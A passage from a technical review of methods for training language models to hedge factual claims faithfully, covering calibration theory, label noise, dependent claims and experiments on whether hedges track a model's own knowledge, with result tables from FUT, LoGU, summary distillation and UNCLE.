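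Even if training preserves the probability of each answer, the model may no longer give the most likely one. Suppose a model names one film director with probability 0.4 and six others with probability 0.1 each. FUT's scale labels the first "somewhat doubtful" and each of the others "impossible". If the hedge opens the sentence, the model chooses it before the name, and "impossible" has a total probability of 0.6. A model that always picks the most likely next word would then name one of the six less likely directors. Placing the hedge after the name avoids this. In the experiments by Eikema and colleagues, "impossible" appeared in 34% of answers with interwoven hedges and 27% of those with appended ones, which fits this calculation but could have other causes.

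They also checked this directly by sampling 20 answers per question before and after training and grouping them by meaning. For the 13B OLMo model, the distributions barely shifted. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reran FUT as a baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Across ten test sets, average accuracy stayed at 31% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 55% to 38% for Qwen3 8B. Some of those sets, such as mathematics problems, are very different from the PopQA questions used in training. The proof covers only the training prompts, so the drop doesn't refute it, but a developer can't rely on the proof for other kinds of question.

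### Cases the model cannot tell apart

Suppose half of a set of claims have an agreement score of 0.9 and half have 0.3, and nothing in the prompt or the text so far helps the model tell them apart. If the model must state a number for each claim, it minimizes the expected squared error, or the expected log loss, by stating the average, 0.6, which is off by 0.3 for every claim.

If the training targets are phrases instead, with "very likely" for one half of the claims and "unlikely" for the other, the model learns to use each phrase half the time, regardless of the claim. If "very likely" is slightly more common in training, a model that always picks the most likely word will use "very likely" for every claim. A constant 0.6, a random mixture and a constant 0.9 all have the same faithfulness score of 0.7, because their average gap is 0.3. Their squared errors differ, at 0.09 for the constant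 0.6 and 0.18 for the other two.

Averaging of this kind may be why the numerical version of FUT, trained on squared error, avoided high scores.

Good overall calibration can hide miscalibration on particular topics. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated over both together. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, in real models, subgroups with the same confidence often differed substantially in accuracy.

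Researchers can partly measure how much a model can predict from the question alone. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) trained small add-on matrices for Qwen 2.5 models of five sizes to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to school math problems before it had written anything. The better a model could do this, the more closely the agreement among its answers matched its accuracy. They argue that on hard problems a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has finished reasoning. If so, a hedge written before the reasoning would have little basis.

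In other cases, a model may have information about its accuracy but not use it when expressing confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in models' internal states that carries well-calibrated information about accuracy and is almost at right angles to the direction that governs stated confidence. Fine-tuning could plausibly connect the two. But if a model has no information that separates two kinds of claim, more training examples won't help it tell them apart.

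### Noise in the labels

An agreement score is an estimate from a few samples. If a claim's true rate of agreement is $p$, the standard error with $N$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With ten samples and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.16, which is wider than any step in FUT's table of phrases. Summary distillation uses eight samples, for a standard error of 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 samples.

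FUT compares each answer with nine others, so the binomial distribution gives the chance of each label:

| Phrase in the target | True rate 0.5 | True rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| impossible or almost impossible | 2% | 0% |
| unlikely | 7% | 0% |
| somewhat doubtful | 16% | 0% |
| possible | 25% | under 1% |
| likely | 41% | 5% |
| quite likely | 7% | 17% |
| very likely | 2% | 39% |
| certain | under 1% | 39% |

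The correct phrase for 0.5 is "possible", but only a quarter of the targets would contain it. "Likely" would be more common because it covers two of the ten possible counts.

Much of this noise can average out. Because the scores are right on average, a model trained to output a number can learn the true rate from many similar questions. A model trained on phrases learns the spread of phrases in the table, and if it always picks the most probable one, it will output "likely" where "possible" is correct.

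Tests have the same problem. Yona and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues both used 20 samples per question. With that many samples, a perfectly faithful hedge on a claim with a true rate of 0.5 would still appear off by about 0.09 on average.

### What each kind of label teaches

Let $h$ stand for everything the model can distinguish about the prompt and the text so far. Training on agreement labels leads it towards

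$$\mathbb{E}[\,S(c)\mid h\,]$$

the expected share of the original model's samples that entail claim $c$. Training on fact-checker verdicts leads it towards

$$\Pr(\text{the checker supports } c\mid h)$$

which includes the checker's mistakes. Both follow from the same averaging as the 0.6 above.

Agreement labels can't distinguish Varnholt's true profession from her false university. Verdicts might teach the model that it is often wrong about obscure scientists' universities but seldom about their professions. It could then hedge the university without knowing that Graz in particular is false.

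Leaving errors out of the targets distorts this second estimate. LoGU's targets for an average Mistral biography hedge about one in six refuted claims and omit the others. At that rate, if the model gets 40 of 100 claims of some kind right but can't tell which, the targets assert those 40, hedge 10 of the wrong ones and omit the other 50. A model that fits these proportions will assert four out of five claims of this kind that it mentions, but on new subjects only about 40% of those assertions will be true. LoGU's preference stage may correct some of this, but SFT alone can't.

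#### Calibration without faithfulness, and the reverse

The Varnholt biographies show that neither calibration nor faithfulness implies the other. The uniform hedge had no calibration error but a faithfulness of only 0.68, while the version hedged to match agreement among samples was perfectly faithful but poorly calibrated. In the extreme case, a model that repeats every claim in all its samples, states each one flatly and is always wrong has a faithfulness of 1 and a calibration error of 1, the worst possible.

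The two goals coincide when agreement is calibrated, so that claims that appear in 70% of samples are true 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this might happen without special training. If a model's most common answers had 70% agreement but were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would reduce the model's loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They conjecture that ordinary pretraining finds such adjustments whenever the model can predict its own answers.

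In more than 650 tests with 50 samples per question, models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Chain-of-thought reasoning often disrupted calibration on math problems, and so did preference training. A version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO was clearly overconfident, while the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated. This is a reason to take labels from a model before preference training, as FUT and summary distillation do.

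Developers have to choose between agreement and accuracy where the two differ, as with the corrected scores described earlier. Liu and colleagues treat this trade-off as inherent and think the right choice depends on the application.

#### Errors repeated with confidence

Even if agreement is calibrated on average, some claims with high agreement are false. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, classifies errors by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their words a high probability:

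| Type of error | Same answer in every sample | Probability of the words | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | no | high | agreement, a second model |
| Entrenched | yes | high | a second model only |
| Confabulation | no | low | agreement, word probabilities, a second model |
| Knotted | yes | low | word probabilities, a second model |

Agreement labels rate both entrenched and knotted errors as almost certainly true. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines such errors more strictly, requiring all 15 further samples to repeat the wrong answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) treats them as a separate kind of harm, because the model is spreading misinformation rather than concealing doubt. Yona and colleagues call them "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

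Chauhan suggests how some entrenched errors arise. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model may repeatedly give a common answer such as "politician". On questions about the least-known subjects in PopQA, 13% of answers by Llama 3 8B and about 30% of those by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both high agreement and high word probabilities. These figures include correct answers, so they are upper limits on the share of entrenched errors. The paper tests only short answers, though it outlines a version of the method for single claims in long texts.

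A second model can also share the first one's misconceptions. A fact-checker that reads a reference text is less likely to share them and can label entrenched errors correctly, but the trained model must still have some sign of these errors in its internal state. Chauhan looked for such a sign in Llama 3 8B, using a simple classifier trained to recognize correct answers to trivia questions. The classifier was tested on questions that have no answer, to which 93% of the model's replies were confident inventions. It did no better than chance when it read the model's last layer, and reached an AUROC of 0.63 on an earlier layer. If these results are typical, training on a fact-checker's verdicts can teach a model to hedge the kinds of claim it often gets wrong, but will teach it to recognize few individual entrenched errors.

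### Claims that depend on one another

Agreement scores treat each claim in an answer separately, although a model writes each one to fit the text before it. Fan and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for five biographies of Rory Byrne, the racing car designer. One described an Irish architect with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all eleven of its claims were false. The claim that he was an architect had an agreement score of 0.6 because three of the five biographies included it.

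The dependence also limits the scores of later claims. A detail that appears only after the model has written "architect" can't have higher agreement than "architect" itself. The other ten claims in this biography scored between 0.2 and 0.6. The agreement among them is weak evidence because they all rest on one premise.

IUQ, the method of Fan and colleagues, tries to remove the influence of context. The model turns each claim into up to three questions and answers them several times in a separate session. It then estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and everything before it. With $Q_c$ for the questions about claim $c$ and $X_q$ for the contradiction in the answers to question $q$, the score is

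$$F(c)=1-\frac{1}{|Q_c|}\sum_{q\in Q_c}X_q$$

Asked directly for Byrne's profession, the model said "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice, which lowered the claim's score to 0.17. IUQ also passes part of the penalty on to later claims through a weight that fades with distance:

$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j\le i}\bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

The last step is unclear. The printed formula defines uncertainty as agreement multiplied by $W$, so a claim with no support from other samples would have zero uncertainty.

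On biographies, the full method raised the average AUROC over six models from 0.833 for plain agreement to 0.864. Little of this gain comes from passing penalties on, which raised the average only from 0.849 to 0.856 in a comparison on four models. Checking the answers against later claims instead of earlier ones shouldn't help if the early context causes the inventions, but it still gave an average of about 0.846 over the six models. So the direct questions are useful, but perhaps half of the gain has little to do with the order of the claims. The direct questions also don't help with entrenched errors, because a model that has wrongly learned that Varnholt studied at Graz will give the same answer in a separate session.

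Developers could use such questions to build training labels, and Recall Rewrite already does something similar when it questions the model about each claim in a human answer. Better labels for single claims would still leave out how the claims are connected. Suppose a biography has ten claims, each hedged at 60%. If the claims are independent, about six will be true, and the chance that all ten are true is 0.6%. If they all depend on whether the model has identified the right person, all ten are true with a 60% chance and none is with a 40% chance. The hedges are identical and equally well calibrated in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would need a sentence such as "I may be confusing her with someone else".

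## Experiments on whether hedges track the model's own knowledge

Suppose a trained model writes "I am not sure when she was born" about Edda Varnholt. It may have some internal measure of how well it knows this particular date, and hedge because that measure is low. It may have learned that the birth dates of obscure scientists are usually hard, and hedge on them whether or not it knows this one. Or it may imitate the cautious style of its training answers, which often include a sentence about something unknown. Call these the confidence, difficulty and style explanations. A model could combine all three, but they make different predictions:

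| | Confidence | Difficulty | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where hedges fall | on facts this model gets wrong | on kinds of fact that models often get wrong | wherever a hedge reads naturally |
| Two equally obscure birth dates, of which the model knows one | hedge only on the unknown one | same treatment for both | same treatment for both |
| Training on hedges built from another model's errors | some loss, depending on how far the two models' knowledge differs | little loss | no loss |

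Hedges based on difficulty would still help readers by warning them about the kinds of fact the model tends to get wrong. But they would often misjudge individual facts, and they could fail on subjects where different kinds of fact are hard.

### Asking the model about each hedged fact

Yang and colleagues use a score they call uncertain accuracy to judge whether LoGU hedges the right claims. They turn each hedged claim into a short question, such as "When was Edda Varnholt born?", and ask the model to answer it. A hedge counts as accurate if the model answers incorrectly, and uncertain accuracy is the share of hedges that are accurate.

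A model that hedged at random would also pass some of the time, because it gets many facts wrong. Its score should be close to the share of all facts it gets wrong when asked directly. Yang and colleagues don't give that share, but the error rate of the untrained model's claims is a rough substitute. The table compares that error rate with uncertain accuracy, using the highest-scoring prompt in each row.

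| Model and question set | Wrong claims before training | Uncertain accuracy, best prompt | SFT only | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bios | 61.2% | 76.6% | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, LongFact | 13.8% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 28.5% | 57.3% | 51.1% | 61.8% |
| Llama, Bios | 48.1% | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Llama, LongFact | 14.5% | 42.2% | 44.8% | 47.5% |
| Llama, WildHallu | 25.6% | 48.6% | 44.6% | 52.8% |

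In every row, the fully trained models' hedges fall on wrong claims more often than random hedges would, which counts against the simplest form of the style explanation. The scores on Bios are the highest but the least impressive by this standard, since random hedges on Mistral's biographies would already be right about 61% of the time. On LongFact, where only about one claim in seven was wrong, the trained models' hedges fall on wrong claims three to four times as often as random hedges would.

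The LongFact scores are still disappointing for a reader, because about half of the hedges leave out facts that the model can state when asked. Mistral's LongFact answers contain roughly two and a half such hedges on average.

Prompting alone also achieves much of the accuracy. On Bios, the best prompt brings Mistral within about four points of the full method and Llama within two, although Yang and colleagues conclude that models prompted to hedge merely mimic expressions of uncertainty. SFT improves little on the best prompt and scores below it on WildHallu. The preference stage then adds between 1 and 11 points, with the largest gains for Mistral on LongFact and WildHallu.

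These results don't show whether hedges track a model's confidence in each fact or only the difficulty of that kind of fact. Many of the hedges on Bios concern dates, which models get wrong more often than nationalities or professions. A model that hedged dates regardless of its confidence in each one could therefore have a much higher error rate on its hedged claims than on its claims overall. Separating the two explanations would require comparing hedged and unhedged facts of the same kind, such as dates.

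### What a wrong answer shows

The test is also a flawed measure of what a model knows because it relies on one answer to each question, so a lucky guess makes a sensible hedge look misplaced. The model in the Varnholt example gives the right birth year 40% of the time, so hedging on that year would fail the test just as often. If a model hedged only on facts it gets right half the time, its uncertain accuracy would be 50%, about the level on LongFact, even though every hedge was reasonable.

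The test measures whether the claims a model hedges are wrong, which can differ from whether the model is uncertain about them. Any hedge on the University of Graz would pass because the model answers that question incorrectly, even though its samples show almost no uncertainty. Yang and colleagues also use GPT-4o to exclude vague hedges, such as one about a person's "early life", so the score depends partly on which claims GPT-4o classifies as specific. The score also excludes errors that the model states without a hedge, so a model could get 100% with a single well-placed hedge per answer.

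A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model, either. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model usually supplies it when given the article's text up to that point. They count it as known if the model also answers each of four questions about it correctly most of the time. Two of the four ask for the fact in reverse. For example, one question might ask where a band played its first concert, and a reverse question might ask which band played its first concert at that club.

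The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. When models designed for reasoning did write it out, they recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. Models missed rare facts more because they failed to recall them than because they had not stored them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read. It directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts, respectively.

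The definitions exaggerate this gap somewhat, because one success is enough to show storage while recall requires success on all four questions. The results also apply less well to the models trained with LoGU, which are much smaller. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Still, a biography gives a model context that a bare question lacks. The model might fail a direct question about a birth year but produce the right year after a sentence about the person's parents. The test would then count an unnecessary hedge as correct.

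UNCLE allows a better test because it gives the model five attempts at each question and uses a fixed list of facts, so hedges can be counted on both known and unknown facts. The scores that Yang and colleagues published imply that Llama with LoGU-style training hedged about 17% of the facts it knew and 41% of those it didn't. The figures for Mistral are 18% and 38%. Both models were thus a little more than twice as likely to hedge a fact if they didn't know it. This is clear evidence that the hedges carry information about what the models know, but the models still failed to hedge most of the facts they didn't know.

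When the same Llama model answered a separate question about each fact, it hedged far more, on about 71% of unknown facts and 36% of known ones. If its hedges depended only on a stable level of confidence in each fact, the form of the question should matter less.

### Training on another model's errors

The difficulty explanation predicts that one model can learn when to hedge from another model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested this by training Llama on LoGU data built from Mistral's answers, so the hedges marked Mistral's errors instead of Llama's. The table shows the results after SFT and DPO.

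| Question set | Source of the training answers | Uncertain accuracy | Support rate | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | Llama | 70.9% | 71.4% | 4.8 |
| Bios | Mistral | 68.1% | 69.2% | 5.9 |
| LongFact | Llama | 47.5% | 91.5% | 2.4 |
| LongFact | Mistral | 44.1% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| WildHallu | Llama | 52.8% | 86.0% | 2.7 |
| WildHallu | Mistral | 50.6% | 82.7% | 3.4 |

Mistral's data gave worse results on all three measures and all three question sets. Yang and colleagues conclude that the preference stage needs data that reflects the specific model's uncertainty.

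The differences are consistent in direction but small. Uncertain accuracy fell by only 2 to 3.5 points. On Bios, where the untrained Llama had a support rate of 51.9%, training on Mistral's errors achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement that training on Llama's own errors did. On LongFact and WildHallu, it achieved nearly three quarters.

Even these small losses may have other causes, because Mistral's answers differ from Llama's in wording and content as well as in where the errors are, and they contain facts that Llama doesn't know. After SFT alone, training on Mistral's data lowered Llama's support rate on Bios to 46.8%, below that of the untrained model, while uncertain accuracy was 69.6%, practically the same as with Llama's own data. At that stage, Mistral's data made Llama's assertions less accurate without affecting where it hedged. Rewriting Llama's own answers with hedges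 placed according to Mistral's errors would be a cleaner test.

The results seem to support the difficulty explanation, but the confidence explanation can also account for them if the two models know mostly the same facts. For example, suppose Llama and Mistral each know 50 of 100 facts, and for 80 of the 100, either both models know the fact or neither does. Mistral then knows 40 of the 50 facts that Llama knows and 10 of the 50 that Llama doesn't. If the training answers are built from Mistral's errors and omit no facts, they assert 80% of the facts that Llama knows and hedge 80% of those it doesn't. Llama's own confidence still predicts these hedges well, so Llama could learn to use it and then hedge correctly even on facts where the two models differ.

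#### Facts that only one of two models knows

Real models overlap about this much. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each classifier's only input was the internal state of a model that had just read the question, either the model that would answer or another one.

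For two of the three models tested, another model's state predicted success across all factual questions about as well as the model's own state did. The model's own state had only a small advantage even over the state of an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for search and comparison and doesn't answer questions. Most of the information that predicts success therefore seems to be about the question.

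The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these questions, the model's own state was the better predictor in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, by about 5%, although predictions of every kind were much less accurate. On mathematics, a model's own state had no advantage even when the models disagreed.

These results suggest that models have some private information about which facts they know, but not much. Yang and colleagues could test hedges the same way, using facts that only Llama or only Mistral knows to check whether the trained Llama's hedges match its own failures or Mistral's. The overall scores in the data-swap test can't show this, because they mostly reflect facts that both models know or neither knows.

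Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, are more skeptical of private knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. The two did about equally well, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

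Their experiment with a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, is more informative. They trained one version on the successes and failures of eight models together, and other versions on those of a single model. The combined version predicted each model's results better than the version trained on that model alone, with an AUROC 0.04 higher on average. It had seen about eight times as many examples, which may explain some of its advantage. But the examples from other models could only help if the models tend to fail on similar questions.

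Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe a set of fact questions on which Llama 3 8B was almost always right in some subject areas and almost never in others. A classifier could predict its errors there just by recognizing the subject. They found that predictors that rely heavily on such shortcuts often fail on other sets of questions.

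### Training only on what a model knows

In a separate experiment with Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues kept the training prompts and settings fixed and varied what share of the claims in the training answers the model already knew. Each version of the training data had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Apart from opinions and other content that requires no factual knowledge, the ordinary answers contained only known claims, only unknown claims, or equal numbers of both, depending on the version. The table shows how Qwen 3 4B did after training on 500 prompts from each question set.

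| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Bios: refusals | Bios: supported claims | Bios: support rate | WildHallu: refusals | WildHallu: supported claims | WildHallu: support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% |

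Refusals made up 14.5% of the training examples in every version, so a model that copied this rate would refuse about 73 of the 500 biographies. The trained models refused 214, 13 or 4, depending on what the other training answers contained. When those answers contain only claims the model knows, a lack of knowledge reliably predicts a refusal, but it stops being a reliable predictor when they also contain claims the model doesn't know. The model appears to have learned this relationship, which is hard to explain as imitation of style.

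Accuracy doesn't follow the share of known claims as closely. Cutting the share from 100% to 50% lowered the support rate on Bios by 12 points, but cutting it from 50% to zero made almost no difference. At least part of the drop comes from the refusals, because a model that declines to write the hardest biographies has fewer chances to make errors.

The versions with unknown claims also had fewer claims per training answer, because the model knew most of the claims in the original answers. Training on shorter answers often makes a model's own answers shorter, and shorter answers tend to be more accurate. This difference would therefore have helped the versions with unknown claims, and may have hidden part of the benefit of training on known ones.

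The experiment used one model and one set of training prompts. It also can't separate confidence from difficulty. The people Qwen doesn't know are mostly obscure, so the model may have learned to refuse requests about obscure people in general. Repeating the experiment with claims that another model knows but Qwen doesn't would help settle this.

#### Filtering by the model's own judgment

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares more sources of training text. The researchers trained three models on Wikipedia biographies or on biographies each model had written itself. They filtered the model-written claims at random, by checking them against Wikipedia, or with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state as it processes a claim to predict whether the claim is true. To keep the comparison fair, they kept the same number of claims in each version of a training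 answer. The table gives the average share of correct claims in biographies of people not in the training data.

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 42.6% | no claims left |
| Model-written, filtered at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
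| Model-written, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model-written, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The random filter shows how much of the accuracy gain comes from saying less. For Mistral, it produced about half of the full improvement. The model's average answer shrank from 63 claims to about 12, and the model refused 28.5% of requests.

The choice of claims accounts for the rest. On biographies, the probe did 4 to 7 points better than the check against Wikipedia, even though the text the probe selected contained more errors. The gain was as large on medical terms but smaller on book and film plots, where it disappeared for Llama 2.

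The researchers interpret the probe as a measure of what the model believes, but they trained it on an external fact-checker's verdicts on claims about a separate group of people. It could instead have learned which kinds of claim tend to be false, as the difficulty explanation suggests. Where the two filters disagreed, the claims that only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than those that only Wikipedia supported. For Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, which can hardly reflect accurately what the model believes. The trained models also omit claims or refuse to answer, so the experiment shows that such a signal is useful for selecting training text, but not that a model uses it to place hedges.

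### Confidence before and after an answer

A model can have information about what it knows without expressing it. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Classical Chinese texts alone. The model gave much lower probability to descriptions of invented historical events than to descriptions of real ones. Yet it used expressions of ignorance more often on familiar prompts (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). The likely reason is a convention of courtly modesty in the texts, in which an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. The rates come from seven stages of a single training run, and the researchers call the difference suggestive. The result still shows that hedges can be purely stylistic when nothing in the training ties them to knowledge.

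Expressed doubt tracks a model's own uncertainty somewhat better in instruction-trained models. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a single direction in models' internal states that controls how much doubt they express. Strengthening it makes answers more cautious regardless of the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the doubt expressed in answers and how much its sampled answers varied in meaning was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure is misleadingly low because the model declined to answer 43% of the questions, and repeated refusals count as high expressed doubt with little variation. Adjusting the direction to match the variation between samples raised the PopQA correlation to 0.34.

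The best evidence that models assess their own answers comes from Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence. They then copied the model's internal state at the line break directly after a low-confidence answer to the same position after a high-confidence answer. This lowered the stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Copying the state one token later did not have this effect. The state at the line break also helped predict the stated confidence after accounting for the probabilities of the answer's words. The model apparently assessed its answer before it reached the request for a rating.

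A model trained to hedge may not be able to use this assessment. In a related test, the researchers changed the internal state just before the answer and found no effect on stated confidence. LoGU's usual hedge, "I am not sure when she was born", contains no date, so the model has no answer to assess when it writes the hedge. It would have to rely on signals available beforehand, like those that Ashuach and colleagues measured. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they knew the answer. The models predicted this well on familiar tasks but were poorly calibrated on new ones.

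FUT's hedges do accompany an answer, but the appended hedges were less faithful than the interwoven ones. If the hedges came mainly from the assessment after the answer, the appended ones should have been more faithful, because they come right after the answer.

FUT also allows a test that controls for the difficulty of the question, because different answers to the same question should get different hedges. If the model rates 1948 as "somewhat doubtful" and 1939 as "impossible" for Edda Varnholt's birth year, its hedges must depend on the answer as well as the question. Eikema and colleagues report that hedges are appropriate on randomly sampled answers as well as on the model's most likely answer, which suggests that FUT's hedges depend on more than the kind of question.

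## Tests on new entities, subjects and answer lengths

If a model has mainly learned which kinds of fact it tends to get wrong, such as the birth dates of obscure scientists, it should hedge reasonably well in other biographies. It might do much worse in an answer about enzymes, where other kinds of fact are hard. Most of the results so far come from questions that resemble the training questions. Several groups have also tested their models on less familiar ground:

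| Training | Test | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Summary distillation on TriviaQA | Jeopardy | source of the questions |
| Summary distillation on TriviaQA | SciQ, BioASQ | source and subject |
| Summary distillation on TriviaQA | biographies | source and task |
| LoGU on Bios, LongFact and WildHallu | ASQA | source and kind of question |
| LoGU-style training on long answers | UNCLE, long questions | source, and a fixed list of facts to cover |
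| LoGU-style training on long answers | UNCLE, short questions | source and length |
| Refusal training on short TriviaQA answers | UNCLE, long questions | source, subject and length |
| FUT on PopQA | Natural Questions, TriviaQA | source and kinds of fact |
| FUT on PopQA | nine sets, including mathematics and multiple choice | source, subject and often task |

Test questions from a new source can still cover entities that appeared in training. Two quiz collections can easily include questions about the same king, for example, and a model could then have memorized which facts about him were hedged in training.

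### From trivia to science and biographies

After training Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA alone, Band and colleagues tested it on four other datasets. Jeopardy questions come from the American quiz show, so they are close to the training questions. SciQ has exam questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and BioASQ has biomedical questions written by experts. In the fourth test, the model wrote biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, and a fact-checker judged every claim instead of one answer per paragraph. The table gives accuracy, then calibration error (ECE).

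| Test set | Unhedged, trained for accuracy | Summary distillation | Summary distillation, then reinforcement learning | Eight fresh samples and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (as in training) | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 | 63.7% / 0.112 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 | 64.5% / 0.104 |
| SciQ | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 | 57.9% / 0.295 |
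| BioASQ | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 | 40.4% / 0.374 |
| Biographies | 39.9% / 0.601 | 44.5% / 0.301 | 46.8% / 0.266 | no result |

The hedged models have a much lower calibration error than the unhedged one on every set. On Jeopardy they do as well as on TriviaQA. On the science questions and the biographies, the final model's error is two to three times as large as on TriviaQA.

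The main reason seems to be that the model's confidence hardly drops when the questions get harder. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For the final model, this gives an average confidence of 76% on TriviaQA, 75% on Jeopardy, 78% on SciQ, and 73% on both BioASQ and the biographies, although its accuracy ranges from 66% down to 39%. The published examples are consistent with this. In three of the four from the science sets, the model assigns exactly 70% confidence to its first choice. That choice is right for the elements between metals and nonmetals and for the gene behind Tay-Sachs disease, but wrong for a question about cell growth, where the correct answer gets 10%.

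The last column of the table shows that eight fresh samples, which Claude 2 merged for each test question, are also badly calibrated on science. After summary distillation alone, the model's error is within 0.02 of theirs on SciQ and BioASQ, compared with a gap of 0.05 on TriviaQA. So the trained model may well predict how far its own samples would agree about as well on science as on trivia, with agreement being a worse guide to the truth on science because the model repeats more of its errors across samples. Reinforcement learning brings the error below that of the fresh samples on both science sets, even though the correct answers in its training came only from trivia.

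A constant hedge would again have a lower calibration error than the trained model, this time on all four tests. A model with the same accuracy that stated 65% for every answer, its success rate on TriviaQA, would have an error of about 0.01 on Jeopardy, 0.08 on SciQ, 0.26 on BioASQ and 0.18 on the biographies. Band and colleagues' plots show that the trained model uses a variety of confidence levels, so readers can learn something from its hedges that they couldn't from a constant one, though the calibration errors alone don't show how much.

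The biographies also became more accurate. Summary distillation alone reached 44.5%, against 39.9% for the researchers' accuracy-trained model, which is surprising because summary distillation never uses correct answers. The researchers attribute the difference to a larger share of claims that are less precise but still objective and correct. For example, in a biography of the South Korean singer Uee, the accuracy-trained model lists her television dramas (the same title three times), while the final hedged model gives a 75% chance that she has won awards, "though I do not know the specifics". The claim about awards is hard to get wrong but not very useful. Merging eight samples probably encourages such claims, since samples share generalities more often than details.

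LoGU's main results come from the same three question sets as its training data, but Yang and colleagues also tested it on ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need answers that cover several interpretations. The support rate rose from 71.3% to 84.3% for Mistral and from 77.9% to 87.3% for Llama. These gains are similar to those on WildHallu, so the improvement carries over to a different kind of question. But the support rate also rises when a model leaves out doubtful facts, and models can choose many of the details they include in ASQA answers.

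### Short and long versions of the same questions

UNCLE makes it harder for the model to omit facts, because each long-answer question lists the facts the answer must cover. It is also the best test of answer length. Yang and colleagues chose 1,066 entities from Wikidata: 319 people, 264 companies, 236 films, 171 astronomical objects and 76 diseases. They wrote about 3,900 questions that need long answers and more than 20,000 that need short ones. The short-answer questions ask for the same facts one at a time and come with reference answers.

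A fact counts as known if at least one of five direct attempts is right. Besides the share of known facts that the model states correctly and the share of unknown facts that it hedges, the researchers report a combined score, which they call expression accuracy:

$$\text{EA}=\frac{|\text{known and stated correctly}|+|\text{unknown and hedged}|}{|\text{all requested facts}|}$$

They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in three ways, each with about 40,000 examples for SFT and 20,000 for preference training. The short training used TriviaQA questions and taught the model to refuse unless all ten of its sampled answers were right. The long training used LoGU data, and the mixture combined the two, with 70% long examples. In the table, "prompt only" is the model without this training, asked to express uncertainty, and all figures are percentages.

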